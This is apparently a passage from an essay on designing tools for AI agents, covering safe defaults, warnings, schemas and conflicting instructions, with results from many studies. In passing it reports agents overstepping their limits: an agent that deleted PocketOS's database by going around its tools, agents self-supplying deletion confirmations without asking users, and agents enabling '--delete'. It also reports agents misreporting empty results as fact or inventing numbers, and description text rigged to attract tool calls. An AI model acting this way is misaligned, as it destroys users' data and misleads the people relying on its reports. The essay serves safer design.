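An agent's preference for one tool over another matters for safety when the tools differ in ways the agent can't see. Suppose one tool for deleting a storage volume allows 48 hours to undo the deletion and another deletes it permanently. If neither description mentions this, a parameter name or the order of the tools in the list could determine which one the agent calls, and therefore whether a mistake can be undone.

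A better name can improve a call even when the agent has only one tool. The shop's programmer could rename `amount` as `amount_in_cents`, which would give the agent the missing unit. The studies of tool choice don't test whether such a name makes agents send 5000 instead of 50, but the results for `recipient_id` suggest that models use parameter names to work out what kind of value to send.

The clearer name could also lead agents to choose the tool less often. Li and colleagues found that models tend to favour parameters that match the form of the request, and the employee asked for a refund of $50. If the shop also connected a refund tool that takes dollars, the agent might choose that one more often. A server company that judged its names only by how often agents chose its tools might then go back to `amount`, even if that led to more wrong refunds.

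None of these experiments tested a name that signals danger, so they don't show whether an agent would be more careful with `dangerously_delete_volume` than with `delete_volume`. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an operation named `volumeDelete`, so a clear name doesn't always prevent a harmful call, though one accident can't show how many others clear names have prevented.

A fair test needs to include both tasks that require deletion and tasks that don't. Otherwise an agent that never used the tool would look careful. The test should also record what the agent does when it avoids the tool, because a frightening name might lead it to replace a tool that can delete only one volume with a shell command that can delete much more.

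A name that signals danger could be useful even if it had no effect on the agent. A person approving the call would see the word "dangerously" in the request, much as a code reviewer sees it in React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. The harness could also require approval for every call to a tool with that word in its name.

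## Do safe defaults protect agents?

Suppose a hosting company gives agents a single tool for deleting storage volumes. An optional parameter determines whether anyone can undo the deletion:

```json
"permanent": {
  "type": "boolean",
  "default": false,
  "description": "Delete immediately, without the 48-hour undo period"
}
```

The default is safe, because an agent that leaves `permanent` out gets the undo period.

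Defaults strongly affect human programmers because most leave optional settings alone. To change a setting, they have to find it in the documentation and work out what its values do, and a programmer whose code already runs has little reason to bother. Most of the Android apps that used ECB mode did so because it was the default. The same habit protected nearly all the developers who opened an encrypted connection in Java, with or without Copilot, because they kept the default check on who had issued the certificate.

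### Fail-safe defaults

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The rule was to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so a user cannot open a file until someone grants access.

Their argument was about what happens when people make mistakes. If an administrator forgets to add an employee to the list of people who may read a file, the employee can't open it, complains, and the administrator corrects the list. If the list instead names the people who may not read the file, forgetting a name lets that person in, and probably nobody notices. MCP follows the same rule, since a tool with no annotations counts as destructive.

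On Saltzer and Schroeder's shared computer, an employee who wants to read a file can't add their own name to the list, but an agent that calls the deletion tool can set `permanent` to true itself. The default therefore protects the volume only if the agent leaves the parameter out or fills it in correctly.

Some tools do require permission from outside the model, by having the harness ask the user before they act. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, found 168 destructive MCP tools that do this by default, and checked what each does if the harness can't pass the question to the user. Only 38 refuse to act. Another 30 act anyway, and the remaining 100 accept, in place of the user's answer, a parameter or code that the model can supply itself.

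Refusing is the fail-safe choice, but it would currently block a lot of legitimate work. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 popular open-source applications. Most of the applications don't show users questions from tools, so an estimated 71% of the pairs would end in a refusal if every tool with no other way to reach the user had to ask through the application.

### Agents that fill in every field

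An agent can fill in an optional parameter without looking it up, by writing a few more words. Some models do this even when they have no basis for choosing a value.

SilentProbe, Li and colleagues' September 2026 study of commercial data services, found by accident that some models fill in parameters whose values they can't know. The researchers gave twelve models, including Grok 4.6, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B, a search tool with twenty parameters for tasks that needed three. One of the other parameters was a cursor, a code from the server that marks where the next page of results begins, which a model can't know before its first search. Two models each filled in a field whose value they couldn't know in every call (58 of 58 and 67 of 67), while five others never did. One model put an asterisk in every field it could see, apparently as a wildcard, although the tool's definition didn't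 mention wildcards.

These were search fields, so the two models might not also override a safety setting. But the result shows that models can differ widely, so testing a default with one model may tell a designer very little about how another will treat it.

Yao and colleagues tested a server that deleted a note only if the call included `confirm=true`. When a user asked for one particular note to be deleted, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash included the confirmation in its first call in 135 of 160 runs (84%), without asking the user. The rate may be lower in ordinary use, because the runs were part of a test of attacks, and in half of them the planted text mentioned the parameter. The model never carried out the planted instructions, and the user did want the note deleted. But if an agent confirms automatically, the parameter won't stop it from deleting the wrong note. Yao and colleagues estimate that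 8.9% of the destructive tools in the official MCP registry rely on a confirmation that the model can supply without asking the user.

Agents also switch on dangerous options that are normally off. Jones and colleagues searched for harmless requests that lead agents to cause harm, and saw agents synchronise folders with options such as `--delete`, which erases files from one folder if they are missing from the other. More than a third of the reworded requests they sorted by theme asked for a tidy result, with phrases such as "clean up" or "only the final version". A user who writes this may only want a neat folder, but the wording gives the agent a reason to turn the option on.

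### Values that the server ignores

A default can also take effect when the agent has filled in the field, if the server discards the value. SilentProbe mainly studied this problem. One of the services searches for people by job level and company size. It expects `vp` for vice presidents and `51,200` for companies with 51 to 200 employees, and a search with those values found 28,417 people. With `vice_president` it found nobody. With `51-200` it found 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no company size, because the server had ignored the value. The server reported success for all these searches.

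Li and colleagues sent 219 altered values to services from 27 companies. When the schema contained a rule that software could check, such as a list of permitted values, a bad value produced an error in all 111 cases. When the rule appeared only in the description, the service gave a wrong or empty result without an error in 44 of 61 cases.

The models could follow a rule in a description if it was complete. But the description of one parameter gave only one example of a department, "executive", and in all 88 attempts the models chose a value the service didn't accept. After the researchers listed the accepted values in the schema, the models made this mistake in none of 89 attempts. The agents rarely recovered from such mistakes. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, they told the user that no such people existed in 41% of runs and made up a number in 12%.

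The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose service they used to make the calls. Monid's schema checker produced 110 of the 111 errors, so the study partly demonstrates the value of a product like theirs. But the checker can only enforce rules in the schema, so the general finding doesn't depend on whose checker it is.

A search tool that ignores a filter gives the user a misleading answer, but a deletion tool that ignores one could do much more harm. Suppose a tool deletes log files, has an optional `older_than` date, and deletes every file if there is no date. If it also ignores dates it can't parse, an agent that enters "last March" deletes all the logs while trying to delete only the old ones. A tool like this should require a date and reject any it can't parse.

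### Memories that change a setting

Many agents keep notes about their users, which the harness adds to later conversations. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes about a user's private life can change the settings of tools the agent uses for that user's work.

In one of the researchers' 105 scenarios, a man named Marcus asks an agent to merge a supplier's product list into a shop's live catalogue. The tool has a setting, `rollback_snapshot`, that saves a copy of the catalogue first. The agent has notes about Marcus, including that he takes three-minute showers and never backs up his phone photos. The researchers counted the setting as degraded if the agent saved the copy when it had no notes but skipped it when it had these.

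The tests covered GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama-3.3-70B, with medium reasoning where available. Notes that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift degraded 38% to 83% of the important settings, depending on the model. Neutral notes, such as one about a coffee preference, degraded 5% to 12%. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant notes reduced its share of degraded settings from 50% to 33%.

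These are worst-case figures because, for each scenario, the researchers had a model write four versions, each meant to influence GPT-5.2 more than the last, and kept the most effective one. The study shows that private notes can change a setting, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary use. It also printed some sample tools in full, and in those every setting was required, so the agent had to choose a value each time and defaults played no part.

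Notes can also record how cautious an agent should be. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete one file without checking first, and the agent saves a note that the user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". An agent with a note like that in its context has a reason to set `permanent` to true the next time it deletes a volume.

An agent's record of its own earlier calls can also make it fail when a tool changes. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had six models, including GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, do a task with a tool and then repeat it after the tool had changed. In one case, the field for a meeting's participants had changed from `attendees` to `guests`. When the new tool definition showed the change, agents that had used the old version completed only 49% of the tasks. Agents with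 no earlier experience completed at least 88%.

This habit weakens one of the main advantages of a default, which is that the designer can change it for everyone at once. If an accident led the hosting company to make deletion recoverable by default, an agent that had learned to send `permanent: true` would probably keep sending it.

### How often a safe default fails

If an agent fills in a field in a share f of calls, and chooses an unsafe value in a share u of those, then its choices make f × u of all calls unsafe. A safe default doesn't prevent this, because the agent has overridden it in those calls.

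Suppose agents delete 10,000 volumes, all of which should stay recoverable. If they fill in `permanent` in 20% of the calls and wrongly set it to true in 5% of those, they permanently delete 100 volumes (10,000 × 0.2 × 0.05). A model that always fills in the field, with the same 5% error rate, would permanently delete 500. If the field didn't exist, agents would permanently delete none through this tool.

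The default determines what happens in the other 8,000 calls. If the default were `true` instead of `false`, those 8,000 volumes would also be permanently lost. So a safe default is still worth having, even though it doesn't help with the 100.

These figures are made up. A company could measure f from its own records by counting how often agents fill in the field. Measuring u is harder because somebody has to find out what each user wanted. The rates from the memory study are not a substitute, because the researchers selected the scenarios to produce bad choices.

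### Checking whether the default was right

A harness could try to reduce u by having a second model check each value before the call runs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested seven such checkers on 630 requests and found that they accepted correct default values 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation. The checkers were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all with reasoning off, and two models built for scoring, CLM and Jev.

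The checkers could see the default in the tool's schema, and defaults were right about as often as the other values (77% against 75%). They seem to have needed a statement that the default applied to the particular request. Repeating the default made little difference. When another model first worked out the expected value and explained why the default was appropriate, four of the checkers accepted 73% to 88% of the correct defaults it had explained. But they also tended to follow the explanation when the researchers changed it to name a wrong value.

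A checker like this could make a safe default less effective. If an agent writes `permanent: false` and the checker rejects it because the user never mentioned an undo period, the agent may try `true` instead. Larger models that reason first may judge defaults better, but the study didn't include any.

### Four ways to offer a risky option

The hosting company could offer permanent deletion in four ways. The table shows how often each would lead to an unwanted permanent deletion.

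| Design | What the agent can call | Share of calls that wrongly delete for good |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default | `delete_volume`, with an optional `permanent` | f × u |
| Required choice | `delete_volume`, with a required `permanent` | u, because f is 1 |
| Separate tool | `delete_volume` and `delete_volume_permanently` | The share that wrongly go to the second tool |
| Option removed | `delete_volume` only | 0 through this tool |

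**A safe default** is the easiest to introduce, because scripts that already set the parameter keep working. Its drawback, apart from the overrides, is that the safe value is sometimes wrong. For example, a customer may be legally required to erase personal data today. If the agent omits `permanent`, the data stays on the company's disks for two more days, and the agent may report that the data is gone.

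**Requiring a choice** can only add mistakes in the example unless it changes how the agent chooses. The 2,000 calls that already filled in the field still produce 100 mistakes, and the 8,000 that relied on the default can now go wrong too. It also breaks every older script that leaves the parameter out. Requiring a choice makes more sense when no default would be safe. For example, a refund tool should make the agent state whether 50 means dollars or cents, because neither is a safe default. Anyone who reviews the call can then see which unit the agent chose.

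A separate tool for permanent deletion lets the company control it without inspecting parameters. The harness can leave that tool out of most agents' lists or require a person's approval for each call. However, adding a tool takes up context and gives the agent another chance to choose wrongly. Models often pick the first of several similar tools, so the tool for recoverable deletion should probably come first, and both descriptions should explain the difference.

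**Removing the option** prevents the mistake most reliably. When Li and colleagues cut their search tool from twenty parameters to the three that the tasks needed, the models stopped filling in values they couldn't know. But the cut also removed the cursor, so an agent could no longer ask for the second page of results. Similarly, an agent without the `permanent` option has to ask a person to make any permanent deletion. If 10 of every 10,000 deletions need to be permanent, handing those 10 to a person is worth it to avoid 100 irreversible mistakes, but if half of them do, the agent is of little use for the job.

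An agent may also find another way to do what the tool no longer allows. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven harnesses on one software task, and just 6 of 21 runs used only the MCP tools the researchers had attached. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes a coding agent with a narrow editing tool that replaces one given piece of text with another. The agent also needed a shell to run tests and build programs, and the shell could delete any file the editing tool was designed to protect.

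The agent that deleted PocketOS's database went around its assigned tools too, so a hosting company also has to limit what its API and tokens allow. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program should have only the permissions its job requires, partly to limit the damage from an accident.

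## Where should instructions and warnings go?

The hosting company also has to decide where to state that a deletion is permanent. Railway's documentation and cURL's manual both contained the right information, but nobody had to open them before making a call.

What developers read also affects the security of their code. According to *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018), Acar and colleagues found in 2016 that usable documentation with working code to copy made a significant difference. Gorski and colleagues tried bringing the advice to the developer instead. They altered PyCrypto, the library whose users had so often chosen ECB mode, to print a warning whenever a program created a weak cipher. The warning identified the problem and the line of code responsible, described the risk, and included secure code to paste in and instructions for switching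 the warning off.

In an online experiment with 53 Python developers, 73% of those who received warnings with advice fixed their insecure code. The warnings had no significant effect on how usable the developers found the library.

This worked because the developers were still writing their programs when they ran the code and saw the warning, and they changed the code before anyone relied on it. A warning that appears after an agent has deleted a volume cannot prevent the deletion. An agent has to receive the advice before the call, or the tool has to refuse the call and explain why.

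### A reader that receives every description

A harness normally sends a tool's description with the request, so the model receives it even when the tool isn't needed. These descriptions can be long. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined a request from Claude Code in which the definitions of 20 tools took up 57,346 of 74,078 characters (77%). The system prompt, which contains the developer's general instructions to the model, took up 13%. One tool, for coordinating several agents, had a description of 19,290 characters. It included an instruction to use the tool only if the user explicitly asked for it, but the harness sent the whole description with a request unrelated to the tool.

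A rule in a tool description reaches the model along with many others, and the model may not follow it. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark published in November, tested models including GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Flash in five harnesses. On the tasks that tested whether agents followed instructions, 30.6% of the failed attempts failed only because the agent broke an instruction. Agents were especially likely to break instructions about the content and format of their answers, when to ask for clarification, and which procedure to follow.

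Many descriptions also leave out information the model needs. Hasan and colleagues had a language model check the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers, and it found at least one defect in 97.1% of them. That figure overstates the problem, because a description counted as defective if it fell short on any one point of a demanding list. Still, 56% didn't clearly state the tool's purpose, and many didn't mention its limitations.

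The researchers then had models write fuller descriptions and tested agents with them on a benchmark. The success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the number of steps rose by 67%, and the agents did worse in 16.67% of cases. Shorter versions often worked as well as the full ones, although the best combination of contents varied with the model and the type of task.

Removing the examples from the descriptions did no measurable harm. This is surprising, since examples helped both developers and models write code. Perhaps examples help less with tool calls because the schema already shows what a call should look like.

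A wrong description may be worse than a thin one. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, models followed a tool's definition even when it gave a false data type. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such errors are common. Of the 10,831 MCP servers it studied, 3,449 (32%) described the meaning of a parameter incorrectly and 3,093 (29%) didn't describe what a tool returned. When models could choose among servers that did the same job, they chose the one with a good description 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

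A model's choice of a tool is weak evidence that the tool's description is good. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models two identical tools, but added a sentence to the second tool's description that called it "the most effective function for this purpose" and urged the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used that tool more than seven times as often as the other, and combining several such edits raised the ratio to more than eleven. The study tested each pair in both orders, so the tools' position didn't cause the effect.

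The extra sentence did not improve the quality of the calls. GPT-4.1 called at least one of the tools correctly in 78.9% of cases with the sentence and 81.0% when the two descriptions were the same. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that models can treat a description as an instruction as well as a source of facts. A tool's maker could use this for safety by adding a sentence such as "Use `archive_volume` instead unless the user has asked for deletion". However, Faghih and colleagues tested only sentences that promoted a tool.

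### Five places for a rule

The hosting company could put its rule about deletion in any of five places. The examples in the table are invented.

| Place | When the model receives it | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Before the conversation | The agent's developer | "Ask the user before you delete a volume." |
| Tool description | With the list of tools | The tool's maker | "Deletes a volume and its backups. Nobody can undo this." |
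| Parameter description | With the list of tools | The tool's maker | "The volume's ID. Look up its environment first." |
| Error message | After the tool refuses a call | The tool's maker | "Not deleted: a live service is using this volume." |
| Tool result | After a call succeeds | The tool's maker | A lookup that returns "environment: production" |

A tool's developer often can't put warnings in the system prompt. A company that offers its tools through MCP doesn't write the system prompts of the agents that use them, and the developers who do may not know which of the tools are dangerous.

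Putting the same safety warning in each of the five places and counting the harmful calls would settle the question, but nobody seems to have published that experiment. Two studies come close in different ways.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether agents follow an instruction more often depending on where it appears. In experiments with models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, agents were told to check a set of files by reading each one individually, although they also had a tool that processed them all in one batch. In 192 sessions, Shin put the instruction in the system prompt, the user's message or the tool description, or repeated it. Agents complied 26% of the time when it was in the tool description and 65% when it was repeated.

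That is a poor result for tool descriptions, where a tool's maker would naturally put a warning. However, the rule concerned a slow way of doing a harmless job, and a model might follow a warning about permanent loss more reliably. The instruction's wording also explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position did. In a separate experiment, Shin removed the batch tool, and compliance rose from 0% to 75%, a bigger change than moving the instruction had made.

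*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) compared the system prompt with the descriptions of fields in a schema, which are the same kind of text as parameter descriptions. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their arguments, using four made-up labels such as "tomil", so they needed the labels' definitions to do better than the 25% expected from guessing. Lin put the definitions in the system prompt in one test and in the schema in another. In a third, the system prompt had the correct definitions and the schema had them swapped. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

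| Model | Reasoning | System prompt | Schema | Right in prompt, wrong in schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 90% | 77% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 91% | 80% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 53% | 54% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Medium | 83% | 82% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Medium | 99% | 98% | 94% |

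Putting the definitions only in the schema worked worse than putting them only in the system prompt for just two of the models, neither of which reasoned first. Stronger models and models that reasoned first used the definitions about equally well from either place. This gives some reason to think Shin's low figure for tool descriptions would improve with newer models, but Lin's models were answering questions and didn't have to give up a convenient shortcut.

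The last column matters more for tool design. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7%, far below chance, so it must have been following the wrong definitions in the schema. GPT-5.5 also lost about a quarter of its correct answers, even with reasoning. If the shop's programmer adds "refund amounts are in cents" to the system prompt but leaves "amount in dollars" in the parameter's description, some models will keep sending dollars. Stating the unit once, in the parameter's description, is safer because every agent that uses the tool will receive it.

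Lin also found that adding a required field for the model's reasoning, placed before the field for the label, helped more than moving the text. It raised scores by 15 to 24 points wherever there was room for improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 82% to 99%, even though it was already reasoning before it answered. A deletion tool could require the agent to state which environment the volume belongs to, and how it knows, before giving the ID. Whether this would prevent wrong deletions is untested, and an agent could always make up the answer.

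### General warnings in the system prompt

An agent's developer can put one safety instruction in the system prompt and have it apply to every tool. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested a paragraph that told models to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and not to access sensitive personal data without permission. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Adding the paragraph raised the share of runs without a forbidden call for every model, from 80% to 95% for Claude and from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2.

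In those runs, however, users asked for something they shouldn't have. The runs with legitimate requests are more informative about accidents. In about 1,300 of these runs for each version of the system prompt, the models made a forbidden call 1.8% of the time without the safety paragraph and 1.9% with it. In one such run, the user only wanted to check a logging setting. DeepSeek looked it up, then called the same tool again without naming a setting and received the entire configuration.

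The safety paragraph probably didn't help here because nothing about the request looked unauthorised. A reminder to write secure code also failed when it didn't specify which data agents should withhold. A paragraph that encouraged the models to call tools "proactively" raised the rate of forbidden calls on legitimate requests to 7.7%. A developer who wants fewer accidents might start by deleting any such encouragement from the system prompt.

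More specific instructions can improve ordinary tool use. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) added a few sentences about multi-turn conversations to a benchmark's system prompt. Small changes like this improved scores as much as further training, and sometimes more.

How an instruction is phrased also affects whether agents follow it. Many coding agents read rules that a project's developers write in a file named AGENTS.md. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, followed direct instructions 78.0% of the time and conditional ones 64.2% of the time. Adding a reason barely changed the rate (77.2%). Developers may need reasons more than agents do, as the mistakes with fixed salts suggest.

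In another of the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b followed prohibitions less often than direct instructions. This is a problem for warnings, most of which are either prohibitions ("never delete a live volume") or conditions ("if the volume is live, ask first"). A direct instruction such as "Look up the volume's environment before each deletion" gives the agent something to do instead. Rewording won't help every model, since Qwen3-Coder-Next complied with each style of rule less than 1.5% of the time.

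### Rules from earlier in the conversation

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting any email. The agent follows the rule. Many messages later, the user asks it to continue with the inbox but doesn't repeat the rule. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 103 scenarios like this one to test whether agents would still follow the rule.

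In some of the field reports of damaged files, the harness had cut the rule from a long conversation. In this study, the rule was still in the model's context, and only about 6,000 tokens of harmless conversation separated it from the task. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs, compared with 1.0% when the user repeated the rule. After a short conversation, the rate was 1.0% with or without the reminder. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen-3.6 broke the rule in 9% to 10% of the long conversations, and the small model Qwen3.5-4B in 31%.

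A general reminder barely helped Qwen3.5-4B, which still broke the rule in 28% of runs. Shen and colleagues had more success repeating the rule itself when it was relevant. In their system, when a user states a rule, a language model records what the rule covers, which operations trigger it (such as "delete") and what it requires. When a later task matches, the harness copies the rule into the new request. This reduced violations to 4.3% of runs, and the agent safely completed more of its tasks.

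*FIRE* (2026) tested whether agents benefit from the text of a rule or just from being interrupted. On 14 tasks, agents succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts when the harness showed them the relevant rule at the moment it applied. They succeeded in 10 when the harness interrupted them at the same moments without showing the rule, and in 11 with no interruption. With so few tasks, the difference between the rule and the empty interruption could be due to chance (p = 0.061), but it fits the results from Shen and colleagues. Gorski and colleagues' warnings also appeared at the right moment and gave specific advice, but their study didn't test the effects of timing and advice separately.

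The reminder can be short. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes a program that detects when agents are using tools badly and sends them a message. For one problem, "strategic fixation", a short reminder led agents to change course substantially in 70% of cases, compared with 59% for a reminder that also suggested a direction.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that assembles the system prompt from the sections that apply to the current situation and adds reminders while the agent works. A tool's maker can't do this, but can put a fact in a result that the agent will receive shortly before needing it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had only an ID to work from. If looking up a volume returned "production, deletion is permanent", an agent would see that warning right before deciding whether to delete the volume.

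### When two instructions conflict

Tool descriptions accumulate rules when someone adds a warning to the end after an accident and leaves the old text above it. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested what models do when two instructions contradict each other, for example about which tool to call first or where to write a file. It tested 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. The Qwen models ran with reasoning on and off, and the gpt-oss models ran only with it on.

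When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models that followed either one chose the first in 72% to 95% of cases. When the instructions were in separate messages, they chose the first in only 23% to 63%. If a tool description ends with a correction to an earlier sentence, a model is therefore likely to follow the earlier sentence instead.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions began with an emphatic order to read a reference file. In four test cases the agent had no tools for reading files, and it kept trying until it ran out of time. Adding an exception below the order fixed two of the cases. Rewriting the exception more forcefully and moving it above the order fixed all four. The new wording may account for some of the improvement, and four cases is a very small sample. Removing the contradiction would have been simpler than making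 the exception override the order.

The system prompt doesn't reliably settle such conflicts either. Companies train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages, and the user's messages over text in tool results. Yet in Laddha and colleagues' tasks about tools and files, every model tested followed a policy less often when it was at the start of the system prompt than when the same text was at the start of a labelled user message. (For gpt-oss, the policy was in the "developer message", which serves the same purpose as the system prompt.) *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models, some of which Laddha and colleagues also tested, on conflicts about things like language and format. Three of the eight, including Gemma-4-31B, gave an instruction more weight when it was in the system prompt, and another three, including two Llama models, gave it less.

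The agent is also unlikely to report the problem. In Laddha and colleagues' main comparison, the models mentioned the conflict or hedged about it in fewer than 3% of replies, based on a keyword count.

Because of prompt injection, a well-trained model should be wary of following instructions in anything a tool returns, including error messages. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) says a tool's output has authority over the agent only if a higher-ranking instruction has given it that authority, as when the system prompt requires the agent to obey a permission checker. An error message should therefore work better if it states a fact, such as "a live service is using this volume", than if it gives a command. The agent's developer can put the command in the system prompt instead, for example "If a tool refuses to delete something, stop and tell the user."

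### Testing a description

A company can look for gaps in its tool descriptions before its customers' agents run into them. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) generates many ordinary user requests for a tool and looks for ones that make the tool return an error or lead the agent to a wrong answer. The researchers tested it on 32 tools from LangChain, a popular kit for building agents, and 35 tools of their own. It found 20 times as many problem requests as two simpler methods that relied on prompting a model.

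The second kind of trouble is harder to detect. If the shop tested `refund_payment` with a request to refund $50, the result would look right. The test would reveal the missing unit only if it also checked how much money the customer received.

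## How many wrong calls can a strict schema prevent?

A schema can make it impossible to write some wrong calls that a description could only warn against. OpenAI's advice to tool designers includes a bad example, `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)`, which allows four combinations of values. Two of them make no sense, because `on` and `off` are either both true or both false. A single parameter, `on`, allows only two values, both of which make sense, so the designer doesn't have to warn callers against contradictory calls. Programmers call this making invalid states unrepresentable.

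Schemas do this mainly with types, required fields and enums, which are fixed lists of permitted values.

### Decoding that follows the schema

A harness can check a call after the model has written it and return an error if the call breaks the schema. Constrained decoding stops the model from writing such a call. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability at each step, and the software running the model picks a token. With constrained decoding, the software first removes every token that could not be part of a call that fits the schema.

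Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. Without constraints, Claude might write `"two"` or `"2"`, which are both text. Suppose two people are travelling and, at the start of the value, the model gives a probability of 60% to a quotation mark, 30% to the digit 2 and 10% to the digit 3. The software that enforces the schema removes the quotation mark and rescales the rest, so 2 rises to 75% and 3 to 25%. The call will then contain a number, but it will be wrong one time in four.

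In strict mode, Claude can name only tools it has been given, and its parameters have to match the schema. This prevents invented tools and undeclared parameters, which *Closed-World Resolution* counts among the most frequently reported failures in production. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists some exceptions. The output may break the schema if Claude refuses a request or reaches its length limit partway through. An enum value may also come back with different capitalization and no error, so the tool's code should ignore case when comparing values.

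Strict mode doesn't support every rule a schema can contain. Anthropic's version rejects schemas that set a minimum or maximum for a number, so the tool's own code has to enforce an upper limit on refunds.

A strict schema also makes defaults harder to use. OpenAI's version makes designers mark every parameter as required, so the model has to write `null` for an optional one instead of leaving it out. Anthropic allows up to 24 optional parameters across all the strict tools in a request. Designers who exceed its limits can make a parameter required even if it has a reasonable default, and have Claude write the default value. If the hosting company did that with `permanent`, the agent could choose the wrong value each time it deleted something.

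### Valid calls with wrong values

Constrained decoding does little to improve the accuracy of a model that already writes valid calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares each call with the expected tool and parameters. The Llama and Mistral models it tested wrote valid calls every time without schema enforcement, and adding enforcement changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

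Weaker models can still choose the wrong tool from a list of real ones. *Brief Is Better* (2026) forced two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, to name an existing tool. Without reasoning first, the smaller model chose the wrong tool in 24.5% of cases and the larger in 9.5%. After brief reasoning, both always chose the right tool, but they got only about 63% of the calls right because of errors in the parameters.

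Enforcing a strict schema can even cause a wrong call. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a model forced to pick from ten tool names cannot answer that none fits, so it might respond to a legal question by calling a weather service. The list needs to include an option to call no tool.

### The same rules as prose and as a schema

Sigdel and Baral tested whether agents make fewer mistakes when they receive a tool's rules as a schema. The agent had eight tasks, which were to find and fix faults in a small software system using tools such as `search_logs` and `apply_patch`. In one group of runs, it received a prose description of the tools. In another, it received a schema with the same rules, generated from the same source. A third group used the schema and added detailed error messages that identified the faulty field. Runs were limited to 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. The table shows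 the average number of faulty calls per run, over 276 runs.

| Tools described in | Malformed | Failed | Valid but wrong | All faulty calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 5.39 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 6.86 |
| Schema | 3.72 | 0 | 3.03 | 6.75 |
| Schema, with detailed errors | 3.72 | 0 | 3.03 | 6.75 |

The schema reduced malformed calls by about a third, but the number of valid calls that were wrong more than tripled, and the total hardly changed. The agent completed no tasks under any condition.

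This pilot study doesn't show that schemas cause valid but wrong calls. It tested only a compressed version of Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, which has half a billion weights and is far too weak for the work. The step limits averaged seven, and nearly every step went wrong whatever the format. When the schema helped the model write a valid call, the call was usually still useless, and the researchers counted it as a different kind of error.

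The study also can't show whether clearer formats help a capable agent finish its work, because no run succeeded. This model made exactly as many mistakes with detailed error messages as without them, but a stronger one might use them to correct its calls. The software also didn't use constrained decoding. The model received the schema as text and could produce calls that violated it, which is why so many malformed calls remained.

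### Harder parameters and stronger models

Frontier models rarely break the schema but still get many values wrong. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited seven of them in *Getting the Parameters Right* and found that only 2.1% of the models' failed calls broke the schema. The rest were valid calls with wrong values.

The researchers then built ParamBench, a set of 1,022 calls to 81 real APIs for managing cloud networks. The model receives the right tool and only has to fill in the parameters. Claude Opus 4.7 got every parameter right in 29.4% of the test calls without examples and 34.5% after seeing three. GPT-5.4 did so in 32.4% without examples and 41.3% with them. Both ran at temperature 0, the least random setting. On a measure that gives partial credit for each correct field, the models scored between 76 and 81 out of 100, so many of the wrong calls had most of their fields correct.

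Yu and colleagues give three reasons why the values are hard to get right:

- **Nesting.** Some values belong several levels deep, such as in a list inside an object inside another list.
- **Dependencies between fields.** One tool requires `NextHopId` only when `NextHopType` is `RouterInterface`.
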